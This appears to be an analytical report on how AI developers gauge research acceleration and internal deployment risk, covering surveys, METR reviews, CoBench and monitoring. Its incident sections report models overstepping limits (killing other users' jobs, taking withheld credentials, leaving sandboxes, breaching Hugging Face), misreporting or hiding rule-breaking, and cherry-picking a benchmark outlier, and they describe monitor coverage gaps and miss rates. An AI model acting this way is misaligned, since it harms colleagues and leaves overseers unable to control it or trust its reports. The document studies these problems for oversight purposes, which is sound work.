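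Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that a customer has to supply an evaluator that compiles, tests and scores each candidate program. Some customers can do this, such as the logistics company FM Logistic, which improved its warehouse routing by 10.4%, saving staff more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Google's internal experience is therefore a reasonable guide for outside users who have a measurable goal and can test candidates automatically, but a poor one for work such as counselling or teaching, where nobody can write a script that scores the results correctly.

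### Success rates and automated review

In May 2026, Anthropic's automated judge rated 76% of sessions as successful on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that this rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, which puts the earlier rate at about 26%. Both rates are proxies for real outcomes, because they leave out bugs that surface later.

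Constant errors by the judge would not explain the rise. If it had wrongly passed 20% of failed sessions and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones throughout, the true success rates would have been about 8% and 75%, an even larger improvement than the one measured. The trend is doubtful only if something changed over those months. Engineers may have checked less as they came to trust the model, or later models may have become better at making unfinished work look finished. The tasks could also have changed, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

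Anthropic could recheck the code from a random sample of the successful sessions after three months. The number of changes that staff had since reverted, or that had caused an incident, would be an outcome signal. The essay doesn't report this number.

Anthropic estimated that its Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This estimate is part outcome data and part proxy. The bugs had real consequences, and people had missed every one, so they were a hard test. But no engineer received the reviewer's warnings at the time, and a busy engineer might have ignored a correct warning if the reviewer also raised many false alarms. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer objects to harmless code.

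The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has yet connected with an incident. Now that the reviewer reads every proposed change, comparing incident rates from before and after it was introduced would give better evidence. The comparison would have to adjust for growth in the amount of code, because total incidents could rise even if the reviewer caught a third of the bugs.

### The next-step study

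A researcher who chooses the wrong experiment may lose a day without causing any error that a server would count. To examine this kind of judgement, Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. The study had the following steps:

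1. In each session, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took a detour, pursuing a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. There were 129 of these moments.
2. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next.
3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

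Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a 95% margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The two ranges overlap slightly, but comparing the models moment by moment could be more precise because both faced the same situations.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so neither figure shows that a model has better judgement than a researcher. It therefore ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

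How the models would do on all decisions depends on how common detours are. Suppose that a share q of decisions are detours like those in the study, and that the rest resemble the strong moves. A model that wins 64% of the first group and 20% of the second would win

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the total. If one decision in ten is a detour, this comes to about 24%. More than two-thirds of decisions would have to be detours for the model to win half. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows why the 64% can't stand alone. It also limits how useful the model's advice would be in practice. At the time of the decision, the researcher doesn't know whether the chosen direction will be a detour, and so doesn't know when to prefer the model's suggestion.

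A judge that knows the ending may also reward a lucky guess and mark down a sensible step that turned out badly. The knowledge is still useful, because a judge that knows a faulty data file caused the crash can recognise that checking the data was a good idea.

Anthropic included the 127 strong moves as a check on judge bias. They rule out a judge that favours Claude's suggestions regardless of content, since it would have favoured them there too, but they don't rule out hindsight bias. In both sets the judge had information about how the researcher's move had worked out. A judge that relied heavily on this information would favour the models at detours and the researchers at strong moves, which is the pattern Anthropic found. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either percentage because the researcher's moves and their consequences were the same for both models, which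 makes hindsight less likely to explain the difference.

The researcher's step had a real outcome, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion. The study compares a real outcome with a predicted one, so its result is a proxy signal. For some problems, such as a crashing training run, a developer could return to the point of decision, try both suggestions and see which leads to the cause sooner. This would take much more work than asking a judge, but it would give an outcome for each suggestion.

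### Outcomes missing from the records

Developers learn whether code is easy to maintain only when they have to change it later. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code before 2025, so most of the code it has written there is recent. Anthropic has also since replaced the models that wrote the oldest of that code. The company's evidence on maintainability is mainly staff opinion.

Security flaws can stay hidden for longer, because a flaw may cause no errors until an attacker uses it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used Mythos Preview to look for such flaws, the model found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software that was already in use. A thousandfold drop in errors therefore does not rule out a serious security flaw in one of the fixes. The project's results suggest that developers could get some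 of the missing information by having each new model search the code that earlier ones wrote, though this would miss any flaws the new model cannot find.

Wrong research conclusions may be the hardest mistakes to notice. For example, a model might write a script that compares two training methods but leaves out any run that crashed. If the new method crashes on the most difficult problems, its average score will look better than it should. The script runs without errors, the researcher is satisfied, and the automated judge records a success. The team may then build further experiments on the mistake.

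Anthropic's experiment with weak supervision of stronger models shows how later work can correct a favourable result. Humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and Claude agents reached a high score after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The limits of the result became apparent only when it did not transfer cleanly to larger models, so a record that ended with the score would have included only the success. Anthropic does not report how many other conclusions reached with Claude's help later proved wrong, and a developer can count only those that somebody tried to replicate or use.

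### Why lines of code measure neither value nor harm

The length of a piece of code has little to do with its effect. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula is seven lines long and recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A single debugging flag crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs. Thousands of lines written for a chart that one person looks at once have little effect. An engineer who deletes a confusing section of code may improve the product while reducing the number of lines.

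Counts of code have grown faster than almost any other figure that developers publish. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that merged changes per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Later counts, which use different measures, showed an eightfold increase over 2024 and then a more than 45-fold increase. Yet in August 2026 the company did not believe that its AI research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Research also depends on computing power and on decisions about what to try, so one would not expect it to speed up as much as code output. Another possible reason for the gap, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggested in October 2025, is that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little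 effort.

Counts of code are also a poor measure of harm. More code gives more opportunities for failure, but the number of failures also depends on the code's quality and where it runs. If a company merges eight times as much code and has twice as many incidents, incidents per line have fallen by three-quarters, but users experience twice as many. People assessing whether the model writes safer code need the rate per line, while those responsible for the service need the total number of incidents.

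Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs, a newer measure than counting lines of code. The company's prototype index draws on Slack messages and other work records. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous.

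This index is more relevant to the pace of automation than a line count, but it measures only who did the work, so a project that Claude led to a wrong conclusion counts as much as one it led to a correct one. To learn about consequences, Anthropic would have to follow the same projects further and compare how often results held up in Claude-led and human-led work. It would also need to adjust for difficulty, since staff may hand over the more predictable projects first.

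Companies also choose which records to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Readers cannot estimate the failure rate from published successes alone, even if every detail is accurate.

Wider access to internal evidence has limited benefits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

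## Evidence from staff surveys and staff judgement

Work records show what staff produced with a model, but not what they would have produced without it, so developers try to find out by asking them. People who use a model all day can answer some questions well, such as whether they had to redo its work yesterday and which tasks they no longer give it. It is harder for them to say how much more they get done because of the model, since they have to estimate what they would have done without it.

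### Estimates from Anthropic's staff

In August 2025, Anthropic collected 132 survey responses from its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and getting about 50% more done. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, that gain was two to three times what they reported for a year earlier, and they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the study is now mainly useful as a baseline.

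Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered productivity answers in bands, such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. Staff gave the year-earlier figures from memory, so the reported growth compares their current impression with a remembered one. Someone impressed by today's model may remember the old one as less useful than it was.

The 27% also affects how to read the 50%. Suppose an engineer who used to do 100 units of work now does 150. If Claude is involved in 60% of that, and 27% of the Claude work is new, about 24 units, roughly half of the gain, are things nobody would have done before. Some of this work may be valuable, but staff had not thought it worth their time until Claude reduced the effort it took.

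A poll in March 2026 dealt with this problem by covering only projects that staff would have worked on anyway. The median respondent among 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams reported producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the question's exact definition, and because METR research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The company still finds the overall claim plausible.

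The two surveys had different respondents and asked a different question, and the model had also improved between them, so the change from 1.5 times to 4 times in seven months should not be read as growth. It is also getting harder for staff to compare working with AI to having no AI at all. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months, and people in that position have little recent experience of working without AI.

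### How far off such estimates can be

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

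The slowdown was measured with models from early 2025 and developers who knew their code unusually well, so it is a poor guide to AI's effect today. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more relevant to Anthropic's polls. They had just done the same kind of work with and without AI, which should have made the comparison easier for them than for Anthropic's staff, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The measured time was about 1.5 times the believed time. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by 1.5 would give about 2.7, but nobody knows whether the error grows, shrinks or stays the same as models improve.

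METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time taken in either group.

Selection made even these estimates doubtful. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI, and METR was also paying $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the speedup. This violates positivity, because a task that a developer refuses to do unaided can never appear in the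 group without AI. METR thought the speedup was probably larger than the data showed, and decided to change the trial's design.

A developer of AI models could avoid much of this difficulty by randomising something its staff would mind less, such as which teams get a new model first. The company could give the new model to a random half of its teams and leave the others on the previous model for two weeks. This would measure what the new model adds to the previous one, which is more useful for deciding what to do with the new model than measuring the gain over having no AI.

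Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027 (METR, 2026). These figures are compatible with a fourfold rise in output, because the extra output may be worth less than the rest.

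The answers were broadly consistent, and METR found only 3% of respondents anomalous enough to remove. This is weak reassurance, though, because a person who overestimates the effect of AI will probably do so in every answer. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, which could have made them more accurate or just more cautious. An early look at what people had publicly produced suggested that the especially high estimates were too high, which gives some support to the view that the staff were more accurate.

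### From personal output to research progress

Safety decisions depend less on how much individual staff gain from AI than on how much those gains speed up AI research as a whole. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic intends the threshold to give early warning of the feedback loop that would drive a fast takeoff.

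Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card reports a survey of technical staff, possibly the same March poll. Staff estimates of their gain in personal output varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. (A geometric mean is less sensitive to a few huge answers. For 2, 2 and 16 it is 4, while the ordinary average is 6.7.) Anthropic argues that a fourfold gain in personal output implies less than a twofold gain in progress. One limit is again computing power, since researchers have to try promising ideas at scale.

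The argument depends on an elasticity, which describes how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If output rises by a factor u and the elasticity e is constant, progress speeds up by a factor of

uᵉ.

If u is 4, progress doubles only if e is at least 0.5. Anthropic does not state its value for e, but it estimates that doubling progress in this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger than staff reported. If doubling takes a 40-fold gain, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%.

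Bottlenecks have a similar effect. If AI makes some steps of a project four times faster but doesn't speed up the others, the project takes half as long only if those steps used to take up at least two-thirds of the time. Anthropic has noticed such bottlenecks in its own work. Human code review has become one, and staff working with the models come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

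Overestimates by staff do not weaken this argument. If the true gain is 2.7 instead of 4, progress is even further from doubling. The conclusion is more sensitive to the elasticity, which outsiders can't check and which could rise. If models find ways to get the same information from experiments that need less computing power, it would limit progress less, and the same increase in research output would produce more progress. A survey about output on individual tasks would not measure this change.

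### The finding on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks to show that a model was below the threshold, because a model that failed them lacked abilities it would presumably need to speed up research substantially. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeds the levels set for top human performance on these tasks, so they can no longer rule out that it crosses the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross it, and gave its staff's extensive daily use of the model as the main reason. They had explored which parts of their work it could automate, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

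The decision was a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of how research was going. Anthropic considers the judgement well informed but admits that its basis is hard to explain to outsiders, and is less confident in it than it was for any earlier model.

Daily use is good evidence for this particular question. The question is whether the model can do the work of Anthropic's researchers, and the staff were trying to get it to do exactly that. They also saw failures that a test with a clear score would miss. The system card describes three, taken from internal reports of problems:

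- A user asked for a tutorial on adapting chip optimisations to a different kind of chip. The user found four separate factual errors in the result, and asked twice for a fact-check, after which there were still errors. The model could work out the right answer when challenged but had not checked its claims before writing them.
- Another user wanted to know whether a piece of padding in some software was necessary. The model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. Then the user told it to run a test, and a single request to Anthropic's own programming interface showed that the padding was not needed.
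- After optimising some code for speed, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were typical of wider problems and easy to share, so they don't show how often the model fails. They also include only errors that somebody noticed. The user who caught the errors in the tutorial knew enough to doubt it, but an error that nobody catches leaves the staff's opinion of the model unchanged or even improves it. Staff can therefore overrate the quality of a model's work. When asked whether a model could replace them, they may instead be too sceptical, because few people enjoy concluding that it could do their job.

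Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Respondents said the model was weak at things such as managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, and verifying its own work. For the previous model, the optimistic numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic did not hold those discussions this time, but suspects that they would have lowered the numbers again.

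Anthropic also used staff testimony to interpret a change in its index of combined benchmark scores. The index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the trend is split. AI speeding up research could have caused this, so Anthropic interviewed the people who made the underlying advances. They confirmed that the models available at the time had given no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the advances are sensitive. External reviewers received more detail.

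People can probably say who had an idea more reliably than they can estimate a productivity multiple. But these interviews concern the models that helped build Mythos Preview. Interviews in April could not have revealed Mythos Preview's effect on its own successors, because that effect had not yet happened.

### What happened to the early claims

During the first weeks of internal use, staff made several specific claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, an apparent discovery was the reliable execution of an approach that a human had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

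This is some of the most useful evidence in the system card because Anthropic checked impressions against what had actually happened. It also shows that early impressions can be inaccurate when they matter most, since the first weeks make up much of the available experience with a model that goes to outside partners after six weeks.

Anthropic acknowledges that following up only on positive claims introduced a selection bias. Impressive claims are more likely than others to be exaggerated, so checking them will tend to reduce the model's apparent contribution even if staff are accurate on average. Nobody looked for cases where the model had contributed more than people realised. For example, a researcher might take a suggestion from the model, develop it for a week and remember it as their own idea. To find out whether staff overestimate the model in general, Anthropic would need to trace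 the history of a random sample of projects, including some for which nobody had made impressive claims about the model.

### METR's review of the earlier survey

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied even more heavily on a survey. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, far from able to automate research fully. Most of Anthropic's tests were already saturated, so it based that judgement mainly on answers from 16 members of staff.

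METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined this reasoning with access to the questionnaire and other unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result in favour of safety that concealed a substantial risk.

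METR also doubted that staff could give calibrated answers at all, citing its own trials. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model predicted what it might do with better tools. A further objection, to the report's logic, was that research could accelerate enormously without being fully automated if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only set the direction. Staff could then truthfully answer that the model cannot replace them, even though the danger remained.

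The survey's framing may have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. Its title named the safety level, its opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the key table concerned abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR classed the framing as a minor issue, along with the sample size. Surveying 160 people instead of 16 would have reduced chance variation but would not have fixed the wide answer band or the leading wording.

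Five of the 16 had initially given an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people whose answers imply danger can only reduce the number of such answers, because no one who answered "unlikely" is asked to reconsider.

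One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which METR's original review described as counting a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR treated the error as a significant issue, but then removed the objection in an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

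METR made several recommendations for future surveys:

- Offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage.
- Survey more people, and state what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Word the questions neutrally.
- Track other signs of acceleration as well, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

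METR concluded that the risk was very low mostly because of evidence from outside the survey. Its own evaluations supported this conclusion, and by then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Mythos Preview was not on general release, so it had no comparable public record when Anthropic made its finding.

### The August 2026 risk report

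Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had seen signs that models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating. Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that it was less confident of this than before.

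The report also introduced CoBench, a test that relies less on opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that a model has to find the root cause of problems inside Anthropic that staff have since solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a stronger model kept for internal use, scored 62.8%.

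CoBench comes closer to an outcome signal than a survey does, because the real cause of each problem is known. The scores are not quite comparable, because Anthropic removed the tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably, which lowers that model's score more than the others'. Mythos 5 still scored lower than Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was no better at this kind of work. The 85% mark is Anthropic's judgement, and diagnosing a problem that someone has already picked out is only part of a researcher's job. The weaknesses that staff had named in April were mostly in other parts of the job, such as understanding priorities and managing a vague task for a week.

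## Evidence from incidents during monitored internal use

An incident occurs when a model does something unwanted in real use, whether or not it causes damage. Evidence from incidents depends less on opinion than survey answers do. If an agent shuts down a colleague's computing jobs or publishes an internal file, staff can establish when it happened, what the user had asked for and who was affected. Developers learn about incidents from staff reports and from monitoring software, which is usually another model that reads agents' transcripts and flags suspicious ones for people to check.

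### What the 24-hour review missed

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of its coding agents for 24 hours, and only a small group had access. Anthropic's specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents. In another, they tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

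The model refused to help with either theft, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the model tended to misrepresent its own work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not. Research leaders reviewed these results before the company lifted the block, and the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored everyday use.

In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough in long agent sessions, the setting it was most worried about. Its automated tester cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that finding it requires many transcripts. Because the deadline was short, the team also focused more on blatant failures.

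Restricting access to a few people limits the damage a bad model can do, but a few people can't reproduce the variety of tasks, permissions and faulty tools that the model encounters when the whole company uses it. A developer could widen the range of tasks at little risk to infrastructure by giving many teams access and keeping the model's permissions narrow. But this wouldn't reveal failures that require broad permissions, and those failures can do the most damage.

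Another weakness of the replayed prompts was that they came from work with earlier models. Staff found Mythos Preview more reliable, often gave it wider permissions and stepped in less. All the versions they used looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on every test that isolates a model's inclinations. The added risk came from the model's greater ability and the new uses it made possible. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Internal use includes this effect, which tests with fixed tasks miss, because staff change what they ask for as they come to trust the model.

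Real work also avoids a problem with artificial tests, which is that the model may suspect it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, evidence from the model's internal workings suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested.

### The incidents and their rates

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. They were of several kinds:

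- A researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- While preparing some code-related material for a member of staff, the model posted it on a public web page, which the user had not wanted.
- In several cases the model gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services and source control.
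- In a few cases it broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and then tried to hide this. In one of them it obtained the exact answer to a question by a prohibited route and did not report it.

The lost evaluation runs and the public file are real outcomes, because people lost work and internal information left the company. Another episode in Anthropic's account is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because few customers will ask a model to escape. In a test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a closed-off computer and contact a researcher. The model did both and then, without being asked, made real posts on public websites describing how it had escaped.

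Anthropic also published upper limits on how often several kinds of behaviour occurred, mostly in earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Published rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to complete a task | Below 0.01% | Completion |
| Starting another agent with wider permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% | Completion |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% | Completion |
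| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | Below 0.0002% | Completion |
| Breaking a rule and then trying to conceal it | Below 0.001% | Interaction |
| Clear cover-ups found by automated monitoring | Below one in a million | Claude Code transcript |

A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. If each session has 200 completions, and 0.01% of completions independently contain an attempt to bypass restrictions, about 2% of sessions contain at least one attempt. The true share is probably lower, because a model that fails at first often tries again, which concentrates attempts in fewer sessions. Readers can't convert between per-completion and per-session rates without knowing how long the sessions were and how the attempts were distributed among them.

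The rates may not hold for customers' use. Anthropic warns that cover-ups could be more frequent in settings where concealment is a more obvious option. For example, a model that prepares accounts for an auditor would probably encounter that option more often than one that fixes bugs.

Anthropic knows more about the cause of attempts to get round restrictions. They were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from finishing. A customer can check how often its own agents meet such obstacles. Suppose that 1% of Anthropic's internal completions involve an obstacle of this kind and that all the attempts occur there. An overall rate of 0.01% then means one attempt per 100 obstacles. A customer using the same model, but whose agents meet an obstacle in 10% of completions, would see attempts in 0.1% of all completions, ten times Anthropic's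 rate.

Anthropic adjusted the model's training at several points with these incidents in mind. Its monitoring found no clear cover-ups by the final version, although staff still reported that the model continued tasks when it should have waited for a person. Finding no clear cover-ups is weak evidence unless the final version had already produced several million transcripts by April.

Outside partners in a small pilot reported no serious incidents, but a pilot that small might well have produced none even if the model behaved just as it had inside Anthropic. Anthropic did not treat the partners' experience as reassurance. Because of what it had seen in internal use, it urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

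### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described its limited internal use of a long-running model that had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training method. Its instructions were to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest rules called for a public submission, and the model left its sandbox to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did no obvious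 harm and may have helped the contest, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published customer data.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time was poorly suited to stopping it.

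OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. A new monitor tracked each run as a whole and could pause it and alert the user. The user could then inspect what the model had done and decide whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model with new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards had improved against kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. It is much weaker evidence that the model no longer tended to get around restrictions, since it still made many attempts.

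OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a rerun, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. The choice of environments adds to this problem. If a model misbehaves in an environment one time in four, three-quarters of reruns will show no misbehavior even if nobody has changed anything. A replay also can't measure how well the safeguards detect a kind of failure that hasn't occurred yet.

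The severity ratings depend partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. It did no harm, but the same action could have destroyed hours of work on another day. A developer that grades incidents only by the damage they caused will underrate near misses like this.

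OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before its report. Those weeks are better evidence than the replay because they involved new work, though limited access meant fewer chances for something to go wrong. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

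In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, so staff would have had more than 30 hours to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

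An alert prevents damage only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Replaying recorded activity can't show whether staff would decide differently next time. An incident in September provides better evidence of how staff respond. When a model in training reached the live internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These events happened in evaluation and training runs, but the same system now covers staff use of Codex.

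### How much monitoring misses

OpenAI published figures for its internal coding agents in March 2026. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were provoking bad behaviour to test the agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues its own hidden aims.

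If the total was 30 million sessions, there was one moderate alert per 30,000 sessions, and alerts from ordinary work were rarer still. By the rule of three, the rate at the highest level would be below one in 10 million sessions if the monitor recognises every such case. OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

Comparing the monitor's flags with employees' reports partly shows how often the monitor misses incidents. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have gone unnoticed. If employees had reported 50 cases, for example, flagging all of them would put the miss rate for similar cases below about 6%. But employees tend to notice obvious misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to recognise. Both could miss a subtle case, and the comparison would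 not reveal it.

A developer can also have people review a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks, along with simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents. Audits work well for common failures but quickly become impractical for rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions and found nothing, up to one session in 1,000 could still contain a missed case, which would be 30,000 sessions out of 30 million.

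Some sessions are not monitored. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring coverage, mainly in custom or local set-ups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that revealed gaps in the monitoring. The researchers estimated that when internal agents ran on GPT-5.5, or on a model that matched or exceeded it, only about 75% to 94% of their traffic qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

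The two coverage figures describe different traffic at different times, so they don't directly contradict each other. Even the smaller gap matters for rare events. A tenth of a percent of 30 million sessions is 30,000 unmonitored sessions, and without further assumptions, data from the monitored sessions can't limit what might have happened in them.

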